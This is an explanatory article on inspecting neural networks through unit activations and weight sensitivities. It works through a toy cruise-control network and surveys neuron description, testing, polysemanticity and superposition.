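# Inspecting a neural network through its unit activations and the sensitivity of its outputs to its weights

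## What activations and weight sensitivities tell you about a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple parts. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the speed of a car, and puts out other numbers, such as a score for each kind of object or a command to the brakes. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's internal numbers, of which there may be a few dozen or many billions. It adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples or earn the rewards that the engineers have supplied. The engineers therefore specify how the network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to find out. These attempts are called interpretability.

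Two of the most basic measurements in interpretability require only the network and some inputs. One records which units become active on a particular input, and the other measures how much the output would change if one of the weights were slightly different. These are different properties, and people who confuse them draw wrong conclusions about what a network is doing.

### Units, weights and layers

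A unit (also called a neuron or node) takes in several numbers and outputs one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. Most units then add another learned number, the bias, which is the same for every input. The unit then passes the total through a simple fixed function. A very common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The result is the unit's activation. With ReLU, a unit is active, or fires, when its activation is above zero.

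In an example from Feucht and Bau's (2024) class notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, a unit receives the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from earlier in the network. Its weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged, so the unit's activation is also 0.666. Another unit receives the same three numbers but has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its total is about −3.02, which ReLU changes to zero. The two units belong to the same layer, a group of units that all receive the same numbers, and their activations become the input to the next layer. The weights are fixed after training, so only the activations change when the network is given a different input.

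Large language models contain the same arithmetic. Their usual design, the transformer, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens. They alternate with MLP layers, which work on each token separately; the letters stand for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a plain layered network. Barez and colleagues write the MLP layer as

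W₂ · σ(W₁ · h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the token's list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases, and σ is a function such as ReLU. The inner part, σ(W₁ · h + b₁), is a list of activations, typically much longer than h. Each entry is one unit, which *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identifies by its layer and its position in the list. For networks that process images, Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" to mean a whole filter, which sweeps across the picture and outputs a map, while others use it to mean a single point on that map.

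Recording activations is easier than interpreting them, partly because one unit may respond to several apparently unrelated things.

### A controller for a car

A network whose output is an action or a command is called a controller, or often a policy in reinforcement learning. The controller below drives a car at a target speed and keeps it from getting too close to the car in front. It is small enough to work out on paper, and its weights were picked by hand, so they are tidier than trained weights would be.

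It has two inputs. The first, x1, is the target speed minus the actual speed in metres per second, so it is positive when the car is too slow. The second, x2, is the number of metres by which the gap ahead is too short, and it is zero when the gap is long enough. Three units read these inputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(−x1)

h3 = ReLU(0.5·x2 − 1)

The command combines them:

u = 0.4·h1 − 0.4·h2 − 1.0·h3

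A positive u means throttle and a negative u means brake. h1 fires when the car is slower than its target, and h2 fires when it is faster. h3 has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero until the gap is more than two metres too short.

Three states of the road are enough to exercise every unit. The last column of the table shows how often each one occurs in a driving log, a recording of 100 states from ordinary use.

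| State | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | u | Times in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: too slow, clear road | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 60 |
| B: too slow, gap too short | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.2 | 3 |
| C: too fast, clear road | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 37 |

In state A only h1 fires, and the command is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, a moderate push on the throttle. In state C only h2 fires, and the car brakes gently. State B has the same speed error as state A, so h1 still adds 0.8. But the gap is six metres too short, so h3 has an activation of 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 and adds −2.0 to the command. The total is −1.2, and the car brakes even though it is below its target speed.

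Real neural cruise controllers are bigger but similar in kind. *NNV* (2020), which presents a tool for checking the safety of neural networks, describes one with five layers of 20 ReLU units. It holds a set speed and keeps a safe distance when there is a car in front. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a benchmark of this type and counts a gap as unsafe when it is shorter than 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second the minimum gap is 52 metres, so a car following at 46 metres, as in state B, would be six metres too close.

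A controller's output also affects its own next input. Braking lowers the car's speed and lengthens the gap, so the network next receives different values of x1 and x2. Engineers call this a closed loop, and they call one run through it, from a starting state to an end, a rollout. In the benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues, the loop repeats ten times a second, and the check covers 50 steps, during which the car in front brakes hard.

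The feedback loop between the controller and the car limits what anyone can conclude from the network alone. In *NNV*, engineers had trained the cruise controller on a simplified, linear model of the car, and it worked well there. With a more realistic nonlinear model, every safety check returned "unsafe". The weights were the same in both cases, but the car responded differently to the commands, so the network received different states as input.

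### Two questions about one command

The table shows that the active units during the braking in state B are h1 and h3, each with an activation of 2. Their effects on the command are very different because h1 reaches it through a weight of 0.4 and h3 through a weight of −1.0. A list of active units therefore narrows the search for what produced the braking, but it does not give each unit's share. One way to test a unit's contribution is ablation, which means replacing its activation (or a weight) with zero or an average value and seeing what changes.

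The second question is how much the output would change if a given weight were different. Suppose an engineer changes the weight on h3 from −1.0 to −1.1. In state B, the command goes from −1.2 to −1.4, so the output changes by twice as much as the weight. For very small changes, that ratio is a derivative, the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes. In *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Through Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026) define the sensitivity of a weight as the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight, on one particular input.

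The last condition matters because the same change to the weight has no effect in state A, where h3 is zero and the weight is therefore multiplied by zero. The change has no effect in state C either. These results don't show that the weight is unimportant, but they do show that the figure of 2 is not a fixed property of the weight.

Muriithi and colleagues also define an aggregate score, which averages the size of the sensitivity over many inputs. This is convenient for ranking millions of weights, but it can hide weights that matter only in rare cases. Over the 100 states in the driving log, the sensitivity of h3's weight averages 0.06, because it is 2 in three states and zero in the other 97. In those three states, though, this weight determines whether the car brakes. Wiest, Ariq and Chowdhury (2026) argue more generally in *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional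 Interpretability* that a single global importance score takes little compute but discards how importance depends on the input. In the image and forecasting networks they studied, the most sensitive groups of weights varied systematically from one input to another.

### Sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs

Much of the published work on sensitivity measures how the output responds to changes in the input, not the weights. The best-known example is the saliency map, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains as the derivative of an image classifier's score for its chosen class with respect to every pixel. The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the score most. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) likewise uses "sensitivity" for the effect of disturbing the input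 data, in a small network for diabetes records and in two standard image classifiers.

The gradient (the list of derivatives) with respect to the inputs is easy to confuse with the gradient with respect to the weights, because both use the same calculus and usually the same software. *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) states that the two are different.

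In the car controller, the command's sensitivity to an input can stay the same while its sensitivity to a weight changes. In state B, shortening the gap by one more metre raises x2 from 6 to 7 and h3's activation from 2 to 2.5. The command falls from −1.2 to −1.7, so its sensitivity to x2 is −0.5 per metre. In a milder case, with the gap only four metres too short, that sensitivity is still −0.5 because the path from x2 to the command runs through the same two weights, 0.5 and −1.0. But h3's activation is 1 instead of 2, which reduces the command's sensitivity to h3's outgoing weight from 2 to 1.

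Sensitivity to the input shows how the output would change if the road were different, such as how much harder the car would brake if the vehicle ahead were a metre closer. Sensitivity to a weight shows how changing that learned number would change the braking, so an engineer can use it to work out which weights to change, and by how much, to make the braking softer. A saliency map is not much help with this. Barez and colleagues note that such maps can pick out the influential regions of an image without revealing how the network represents them or uses them from layer to layer. They add that some methods for scoring inputs have turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a bad sign in a method meant to explain what those parameters do.

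### Why anyone would want the braking explained

To a passenger, state B may look like a fault, because the car is slower than it should be and it brakes. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), spent more than four years investigating reports of "phantom braking" in Teslas on adaptive cruise control. The investigation covered 695,000 cars, and the agency received 1,182 complaints. A typical complaint described the car losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road with no vehicle ahead in the lane. The agency identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The record for heavy trucks is worse. In 2025 NHTSA stepped up an inquiry into false emergency braking in Daimler trucks, where the reports included 24 crashes and one fatal incident.

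After an event like that, an engineer needs to know where the command came from, because different causes need different repairs. Suppose the toy car brakes on an empty road. If the log shows x2 = 6 and h3 firing, the network has responded as its weights specify, and the error is in whatever measured the gap. If the log shows x2 = 0 and the car still brakes below its target speed, some weight or bias is wrong. Both kinds of cause were possible in the Tesla case. NHTSA observed that some of the complaint data corresponded with the company's move in mid-2021 from radar plus cameras to cameras alone, and that Tesla had issued software updates in early 2022 aimed at the programming behind unexpected slowdowns.

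Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* that nobody can fully verify an opaque system of this kind before use, so some failures are inevitable, and people need explanations of them to fix the system and trust it again.

State B is also the state that ordinary testing is most likely to miss. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* that driving data consist largely of uneventful scenes, so a crude rule can score well and still fail badly in the rare scene where it is unsafe. They found that driving networks with good overall results often failed to predict the movements of nearby vehicles in time when a collision was close.

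The toy log has the same weakness. A controller without h3, u = 0.4·x1, gives the same command as the full controller in states A and C, which make up 97 of the 100 recorded states. In the other three, it would set the throttle to 0.8 even though the car in front is already six metres too close.

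## Recording activations and describing what makes a unit fire

How often a unit fires depends on which inputs an engineer records. In the driving log, h1 fires in 63 of the 100 states, h2 in 37 and h3 in only 3, because the log contains few short gaps to the car ahead. Analysts sometimes skip units that rarely fire, to avoid explaining units that do very little. A cut-off of 5% would exclude h3, although it is the only unit in the toy controller that can brake for the car ahead.

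### Choosing the inputs

The easiest inputs to obtain are logged data, which show what the machine encountered in ordinary use and how often. Their drawback for controllers is that they reflect the behavior of whoever or whatever was driving at the time. If an older version of the software kept long gaps, the log will contain few short ones.

Fresh rollouts avoid this problem. The engineer runs the current controller in a simulator and records its unit activations at every step, so the states are the ones that its own commands lead to, including any that result from its mistakes. But a controller that works well rarely enters dangerous states, so its rollouts contain as few emergencies as the log.

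That leaves constructed cases, where the engineer sets the inputs by hand. For the toy controller, the engineer could hold x1 at 2 and raise x2 from zero to ten metres. This method reaches rare states directly. It can also produce impossible states, such as a spacecraft high in the air with both legs on the ground, and a unit's behaviour in those states may not matter.

A language model's units can look meaningless if the texts used to record their activations are poorly chosen. The developers of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, had this problem with a small model trained on Python code. Existing collections of Python contained comments, variable names and strings with words absent from the model's training data, and the examples that activated its units most strongly were uninterpretable. The developers replaced the unfamiliar text and got more readable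 results from the same model.

### Choosing where to read

An engineer can read a unit before or after its nonlinearity, the fixed function at the end. In state A, h3's total is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. If the gap were 1.9 metres too short, the total would be −0.05, which ReLU would also turn into zero. The rest of the network receives the same zero in both cases, so the reading after ReLU is the right one for finding what affected the command. The reading before ReLU shows that the unit was close to firing in the second case.

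Many recent language models use gated units, which need more care. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe such a unit as having two sets of incoming weights. Its activation is

σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the token's list of numbers and σ is the nonlinear function. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be strongly negative too, and the unit then subtracts from the model's running list of numbers what it would otherwise add. An analyst who records only positive activations will miss this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model made by Meta. One of its units promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, the name of a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the name of the man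 credited with the fourth Gospel. It does so through negative activations.

In a transformer, one can also read the running list, which researchers call the residual stream, or the output of an attention layer instead of the units. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026) compares these options for recognising events with three multimodal language models. The MLP units worked best on all four measures. On XD-Violence, a collection of videos for detecting violence, they beat the residual stream by 4.45 to 6.71 percentage points of average precision. The comparison covers one task read from one layer, so it doesn't settle where to look in general, but it suggests that individual units can be a good choice.

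### Summarising the readings

Thousands of readings are too many to look at, so we summarise them. Here are the simplest summaries for the toy log.

| Unit | Share of states in which it fires | Mean when active | Mean over all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 63% | 2 | 1.26 |
| h2 | 37% | 1 | 0.37 |
| h3 | 3% | 2 | 0.06 |

h3 fires as strongly as h1 when it is active, but it is active so rarely that its mean over all states looks negligible. Both the share of states in which a unit is active and its mean activation in those states are therefore worth recording for every unit.

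A response curve plots a unit's activation against one input while the others stay fixed. For h3, the curve stays at zero until the gap is two metres too short, then rises by 0.5 for every further metre. That threshold, which the table doesn't show, matters to an engineer who wants to know why the car doesn't react to a gap that is one metre too short.

Reducing each reading to "on" or "off" also discards information. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that when a unit in a language model responds to several concepts, each concept tends to produce activations in a different range, with little overlap. An on/off record would not distinguish these concepts.

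In a controller, the most useful way to describe a unit is often by when it fires. Suppose the car is 2 metres per second too slow throughout, and the gap shortens by one metre every tenth of a second. When the gap is three metres too short, h3 reaches 0.5 and the command is still positive, at 0.3. A tenth of a second later, h3 reaches 1, the command falls to −0.2, and the car begins to brake. So h3 starts to rise just before the car brakes. Because h1 stays at 2, it can't account for the change in the command.

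In a closed loop, h1 wouldn't stay at 2 for long. Braking slows the car further below its target speed, which makes h1 rise. This rise is a consequence of the braking, and h1 itself pushes towards the throttle. But because h1 rises along with the braking, someone who only calculated correlations over the whole rollout might conclude that h1 had helped to cause the braking. Lining the readings up around the moment when braking starts makes this mistake harder to make.

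### Strongest examples and synthesised inputs

The simplest way to describe a unit is to sort the inputs by its activation and look at those at the top. For h3, these are the three recordings of state B, and a person who watched them would soon notice the short gap. But they would also notice everything else the recordings had in common. If all three showed lorries cutting in on a motorway, "lorry cutting in" would look like a good description. If the log came from city streets, "car stopping at a light" might look like a good description instead. The unit would be the same in both cases, since it receives only x2.

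According to Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, and showed in 2021 that the explanation of a unit depends on the data used to find its top activations. They called this effect an interpretability illusion. An obvious precaution is to repeat the search on a second, unrelated collection of inputs.

The examples that activate a unit most strongly also don't show what it responds to at lower activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that the strongest activations of a unit in a language model can have a single clear meaning even though the unit responds to several different things across its broader range. It helps to sample examples at medium and low activations too.

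Instead of searching for an input that activates the unit, one can make one. As Feucht and Bau recount, Dumitru Erhan proposed this in 2009, and it is now known as activation maximisation. The goal is the input

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

which means the input x that gives the unit h its highest activation among all inputs of a fixed overall size ρ. The procedure begins with a random input, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to that input, changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. In a network trained on handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for units in early layers and whole digits for units in late ones.

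Without the limit on input size, h3, for example, would have no maximum, because shortening the gap always increases its activation. With ρ = 10, the input that maximises h3 is x1 = 0 and x2 = 10, which describes a car at its target speed with a gap ten metres too short. If the search starts where h3 is zero, the gradient after ReLU is also zero and gives no direction to move in, so the search has to maximise the total before ReLU instead.

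The answer for h3 is correct and easy to read, but the log contains no such state. This gap between synthetic and real inputs is a serious weakness with images. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to the networks' behaviour on natural images. That requires deliberate tampering, but they also found that ordinary networks process synthesised images very differently from natural ones. A visualisation is therefore a hypothesis about the unit that still has to be checked on real inputs.

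### Matching a unit to labelled concepts

If the inputs already carry labels, a computer can look for the label that best fits each unit. The classic method is Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 for networks that process images. Feucht and Bau describe its use on a network that recognises scenes. For each filter, the method marks the regions of an image where the activation is in its top 1%. A separate network labels the parts of the same image as "snow", "head" and so on. The method then measures how far the marked regions coincide with each label, using an overlap score:

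overlap = (places where the unit is active and the concept is present) ÷ (places where either is true)

The score, usually called intersection over union or Jaccard similarity, is 1 if the unit and the concept always occur together and 0 if they never do. In the later layers of the scene network, it identified filters that responded consistently to aeroplanes, heads and fur.

The same calculation works for the toy log, with states in place of regions. Suppose we describe h1 as "the car is accelerating". The unit fires in 63 states, and the command is positive in 60 of those and in no others, so the overlap is 60 ÷ 63, or 0.95. The description is wrong only in the three states where h1 fires and the car brakes, but those states matter most. A high overlap score therefore doesn't rule out mistakes in rare states.

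The score also depends on which states are missing from the log. "The gap is too short" has a perfect overlap of 1 with h3 because the log contains no gaps that are too short by less than two metres. If we add three states in which the gap is one metre too short, h3 does not fire in them, and the overlap falls to 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, even though the unit and the description are unchanged.

### Formulas for a lunar lander and a blackjack player

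People can name the parts of a picture, but the state of a machine is a list of numbers, and nobody has labelled which speeds, for example, count as fast. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) generated such labels automatically and used them to describe the units of two game-playing agents.

One agent lands a spacecraft in a simulator called LunarLander. This agent's eight inputs are the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its speed in each direction, its angle, its rotation speed, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. The other agent plays blackjack and receives its own total, the dealer's visible card, and whether it holds an ace that can count as eleven. Each agent's network has three layers of 64 units and estimates the future reward from each possible action. The agent takes the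 action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is the value of the state.

Jiang and colleagues cut each continuous input into intervals at the points where the value changes most. They score a possible cut by how much it reduces the variance of the values:

reduction = Var(all) − [share below × Var(below) + share above × Var(above)]

Suppose the car's gap is 0, 1, 5 and 6 metres too short in four states, and the values of those states are 10, 10, 2 and 2. The variance is 16. A cut at three metres puts equal values together on each side, so no variance remains and the reduction is 16. A cut at half a metre leaves 10, 2 and 2 on the same side, and the reduction is only 5.3. The method would therefore put the threshold at about three metres. (h3's own threshold is two metres, which shows that the intervals need not coincide with the boundaries that units use.)

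For the lander, they chose four intervals per input because further cuts improved the approximation of the values very little. The cuts for vertical speed were at −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07, and they named the four intervals "fast descent", "slow descent", "stable hovering" and "ascent". The cuts come from the agent, but the names are human interpretations, and "stable hovering" is a rather generous one because it includes a craft sinking at 0.47 units per second.

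Jiang and colleagues then recorded which units fired in 10,000 states and looked for the logical formula that best matched each unit's firing, as measured by Jaccard score. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. It starts from single conditions, such as "left leg on the ground", extends them with AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and extends those again, up to a length of five.

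Some descriptions fit their units very closely. Unit 19 matches "left leg on the ground AND right leg on the ground" with a score of 0.984, so it plausibly registers a landing.

Unit 41 scores even higher, 0.999, but its formula is complicated. Roughly, it is true when the right leg is off the ground and the craft is either rotating in one direction or drifting sideways at a moderate speed, or when the craft is moving fast to the right, or when it is very high up. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a detector of "high-energy" states. The thresholds in the paper don't fit that interpretation well, because the "moderate" interval for sideways speed runs from −0.34 to 0.48, which includes zero. The formula seems to cover most states in which the craft is in the air. The boundary for "very high up" is also uncertain, because the paper's table gives 1.37 and its text gives 0.91.

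A formula can also get a high Jaccard score just because the unit is nearly always on. A formula that is true in every state has a score equal to the share of states in which the unit fires. "Always" scores 0.63 for h1, and it would score 0.95 for a unit that fired 95% of the time. So a score like unit 41's is hard to interpret without comparing it with the unit's firing rate.

To check that the formulas were relevant to the agents' behaviour, Jiang and colleagues changed the state so that a unit's condition no longer held, then observed the unit's activation and the agent's action. They report the following examples.

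| Agent | Unit and its condition | Change to the state | Unit's reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 5: craft to the right of the pad | horizontal position 0.27 → −0.24 | 4.00 → −4.48 | left engine → main engine |
| Blackjack | 28: own total at least 17 | total 20 → 14 | 2.04 → −1.03 | stick → hit |
| Blackjack | 13: own total at most 10 | total 6 → 17 | 2.04 → −6.89 | hit → stick |
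| Blackjack | 17: dealer's card at least 7 | card 9 → 5 | 1.07 → −0.92 | hit → stick |

(The negative readings must come from before the ReLU.)

This evidence doesn't establish Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations are causal and that unit 5 is a trigger for correcting the craft's position. Moving the craft from one side of the pad to the other changes every unit that depends on horizontal position, and any of them could have switched the engine. The card player example has the same problem. The paper gives unit 28's outgoing weights as 0.37 for sticking and 0.16 for hitting, so an activation of 2.04 adds about 0.43 more to sticking than to hitting. Whether that difference determined the player's choice depends on what the other 63 units contributed, and many of them presumably changed as well when the total fell from 20 to 14.

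A unit can pass the state-change test without affecting the command. We can add a fourth unit to the toy controller, h4 = ReLU(0.5·x2 − 1), with the same formula as h3 but an outgoing weight of zero. h4 fires whenever h3 does, so every description fits both equally well. When we lengthen the gap in state B, h4 switches off at the same moment as the car stops braking, so it passes the test despite having no effect on the command. The test does establish that the described condition controls the unit, and that the same change in the state alters the action. Showing that the unit carries the influence from the condition to the action requires changing the unit while leaving the state alone.

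Two of the study's choices limit how far its results extend to safety. First, it analysed only units that were active in at least 5% of the sampled states, to leave out dead or redundant ones. This filter would delete h3. A better filter for a controller would look at each kind of situation separately and keep any unit that fires often in at least one of them. Second, Jiang and colleagues chose the network's size partly for readability. Wider networks earned similar rewards, but their units matched the formulas less well, so one shouldn't expect scores like these from a larger controller.

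### Descriptions written by a language model

A formula can only use conditions already on the list, but a language model can describe a unit in its own words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this for all 307,200 units of an older model, GPT-2. For each unit, they showed GPT-4 passages of text together with the unit's activations and asked for a short explanation. They then had GPT-4 use only that explanation to predict the unit's activation on each token of other passages, and compared the predictions with the real activations.

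Just over 1,000 of the units, about a third of one percent, received an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, which did the work, acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the units responded to them.

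The approach has since become routine. By November 2026, Neuronpedia offered 8.6 million units from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents open software for writing and scoring descriptions in bulk. It describes the features of sparse autoencoders, but the method is the same for units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few items from a much longer list.

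Newer work has mostly changed what the describing model is given. *ADAG* (2026) marks the tokens on which a unit fires and instructs the model not to explain an activation by later words, since it can depend only on the words up to that point. It uses separate instructions for describing which continuations the unit contributes to. *NeuronScope* (2026) first sorts the passages that activate a unit into groups with different meanings, then describes each group separately and revises the descriptions after checking them against the activations.

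Avrahamy and colleagues start by multiplying a unit's weights by the model's vocabulary table, which gives every word a score. If the unit stands for one clear concept, a handful of words get extreme scores and the rest stay close to the average, a pattern called high kurtosis. For a unit that doesn't stand for one clear concept, they search for nearby directions with higher kurtosis, one after another, and treat each as a separate strand of what the unit does. This step uses no input text. A language model then describes each strand from its top words and some example passages, and merges the descriptions. In head-to-head comparisons, these descriptions won two to three times as often as ones based on the examples that activate the unit most strongly. This fits the earlier concern that top-activating examples show only the part of a unit's behaviour that a particular collection of text brings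 out.

There is some evidence that such descriptions are good enough to use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used units to detect harmful text, choosing them with the help of their descriptions, the examples that activated them most strongly, and their effects on the output. The units generally worked better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that units could be described concisely, contrary to much of the field's experience since 2023.

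### Testing a description

A description can be fluent but wrong, so researchers test descriptions on inputs that weren't used to write them. The easiest test to run is detection. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model describes a unit, then receives only that description and 20 new examples, half of which make the unit fire, and has to say which ones do. Over 100 units, it was right 86.6% of the time for a transformer that allows only a few units to be active at once. That was 43% better than its accuracy for an ordinary transformer of similar quality, which was therefore about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

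Simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues used, is more demanding because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

A weak description can still do well on the wrong measure. For example, "the car is below its target speed" fits all three inputs where h3 fires, so it gets a perfect score on a test that checks only those inputs. But it also fits 60 states in which h3 does not fire. The overlap score counts those states too and is only 3 ÷ 63, or 0.05. Plain accuracy is an even worse measure for a rare unit, because "h3 never fires" is right 97% of the time.

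In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit, most of them from published studies. They randomly removed half the labels of a correct description to imitate one that is too narrow, and in a second check they randomly doubled the labels to imitate one that is too vague. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five did: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap score, the F1-score (which balances missed cases against false alarms), and the area under the precision-recall curve (which does the same across all possible thresholds). Checking only the inputs on which the unit fires most strongly, perhaps the most common test, never detected a description that was too vague.

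How the test inputs are sampled matters just as much. Many studies mix a unit's strongest examples with random ones, because random examples alone would rarely activate it. Correlation detected the extra labels for more than 99% of the units with ordinary sampling, but for only about 60% with the mixed sample. For a unit like h3, however, a random sample of 20 states would probably contain no braking. The test could use many more states, or it could include extra braking states and then weight the results to match how often such states occur on the road.

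Chen found a different kind of flaw, in how the test items are built. In fuzzing, a popular test, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. In the stored tests on Neuronpedia, passages where the feature was inactive had an average of 3.6 marks, while those where it was active had 1.9. A counting rule, given the number of marks in inactive passages, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the description. Language models that used the description achieved 0.838.

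This doesn't prove that the language models had been counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that both kinds carried similar marks, the counting rule dropped to chance, but the one original scorer that could be rerun did as well as before. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. The problem is that a score of 0.84 is not impressive when a rule with no access to the description gets 0.97. Chen's remedy is to report the best such rule's score beside every other score and to repeat the test with the descriptions shuffled. On passages cut at random places, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it received the right description, and 0.013 when it received another feature's.

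Writing new inputs is a stronger test, because the description has to predict responses to inputs that weren't in the data. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 texts that fitted a description and 40 that didn't, then checked whether the unit responded more strongly to the fitting ones. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of their descriptions passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same idea to nerve cells in the visual cortex of macaques, using computer models in place of the cells. It describes the cells in words and generates images from those words. In area V4, 96.1% of the cells responded to the images meant to excite them at a level above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images.

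A controller's inputs are numbers, so the test is easy to make exact. If the description of h3 is "the gap is more than two metres too short", an engineer can set x2 to 1.9 and 2.1 at a range of speeds and see whether the unit switches on between them. Inputs that just miss the description are important because, as Oikarinen and colleagues warn, tests based on generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow. Inputs written to fit a narrow description will activate the unit, but the test omits other inputs that would also activate it. For example, "too slow, with a short gap" would pass for h1, although h1 fires in 60 states where the gap is fine.

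*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a strict version of these tests to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 units, checking whether each unit fired on all the texts that mention a concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates. The paper also tested whether the units had the causal role that the explanations implied, and found little evidence that they did.

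A description can be right about when a unit fires and still leave out what the unit does. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that fires on full stops, which might be helping the network capitalise the next word or count sentences. Llama's "John" unit is a real case, since the automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. In the toy controller, "the car is too slow" and "the gap is more than two metres too short" accurately describe when h1 and h3 fire, but an engineer with only those descriptions couldn't tell which unit opens the throttle and which applies the brakes.

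## When one unit seems to do several jobs

Sometimes the occasions on which a unit fires have nothing obvious in common. Suppose the car controller has a third input, x3, which is the steepness of a descent in percent and is zero on level ground. A new unit takes the place of h3 and keeps its outgoing weight of −1.0:

h5 = ReLU(0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 − 1)

On level roads the controller behaves exactly as before. But h5 also reaches 2 on a 6% descent with no car ahead, so an engineer who sorted a log by h5's activation would find records of lorries cutting in on a motorway mixed with records of empty mountain roads.

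Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Changing such a unit's weights to fix one behavior can damage another. If passengers complain that the car brakes too hard on hills, the engineer might halve h5's outgoing weight to −0.5. In state B, this would change the command from −1.2 to −0.2, and the car would hardly brake for the vehicle in front.

The best-known real example is a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a single unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Short descriptions fit units like these badly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 units, or 1.7%.

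The word "apparently" in the definition matters, though, because the number of jobs h5 has depends on whether we count its triggers or its effects. Both triggers lead to the same action, so someone could describe h5 as a single detector of reasons to slow down.

### Fitting three concepts into two units

The most influential explanation for why training produces mixed units is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks store more concepts than they have units by letting the concepts overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to understand completely. They found that polysemantic units arose when the networks stored extra concepts that were sparse (each rarely present).

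A geometric example shows how this can work. A car might need to register three hazards using two units whose activations can be negative.

| Hazard present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Short gap | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Red light | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Drawn on paper, the three rows are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To read a hazard back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that hazard's row, adds the results and applies ReLU. When only a pedestrian is present, the pedestrian reading is (−0.5)² + 0.87², which rounds to 1. The other two readings are both about −0.5, and ReLU sets them to zero. Two units can therefore store three hazards without error, provided only one hazard is present at a time.

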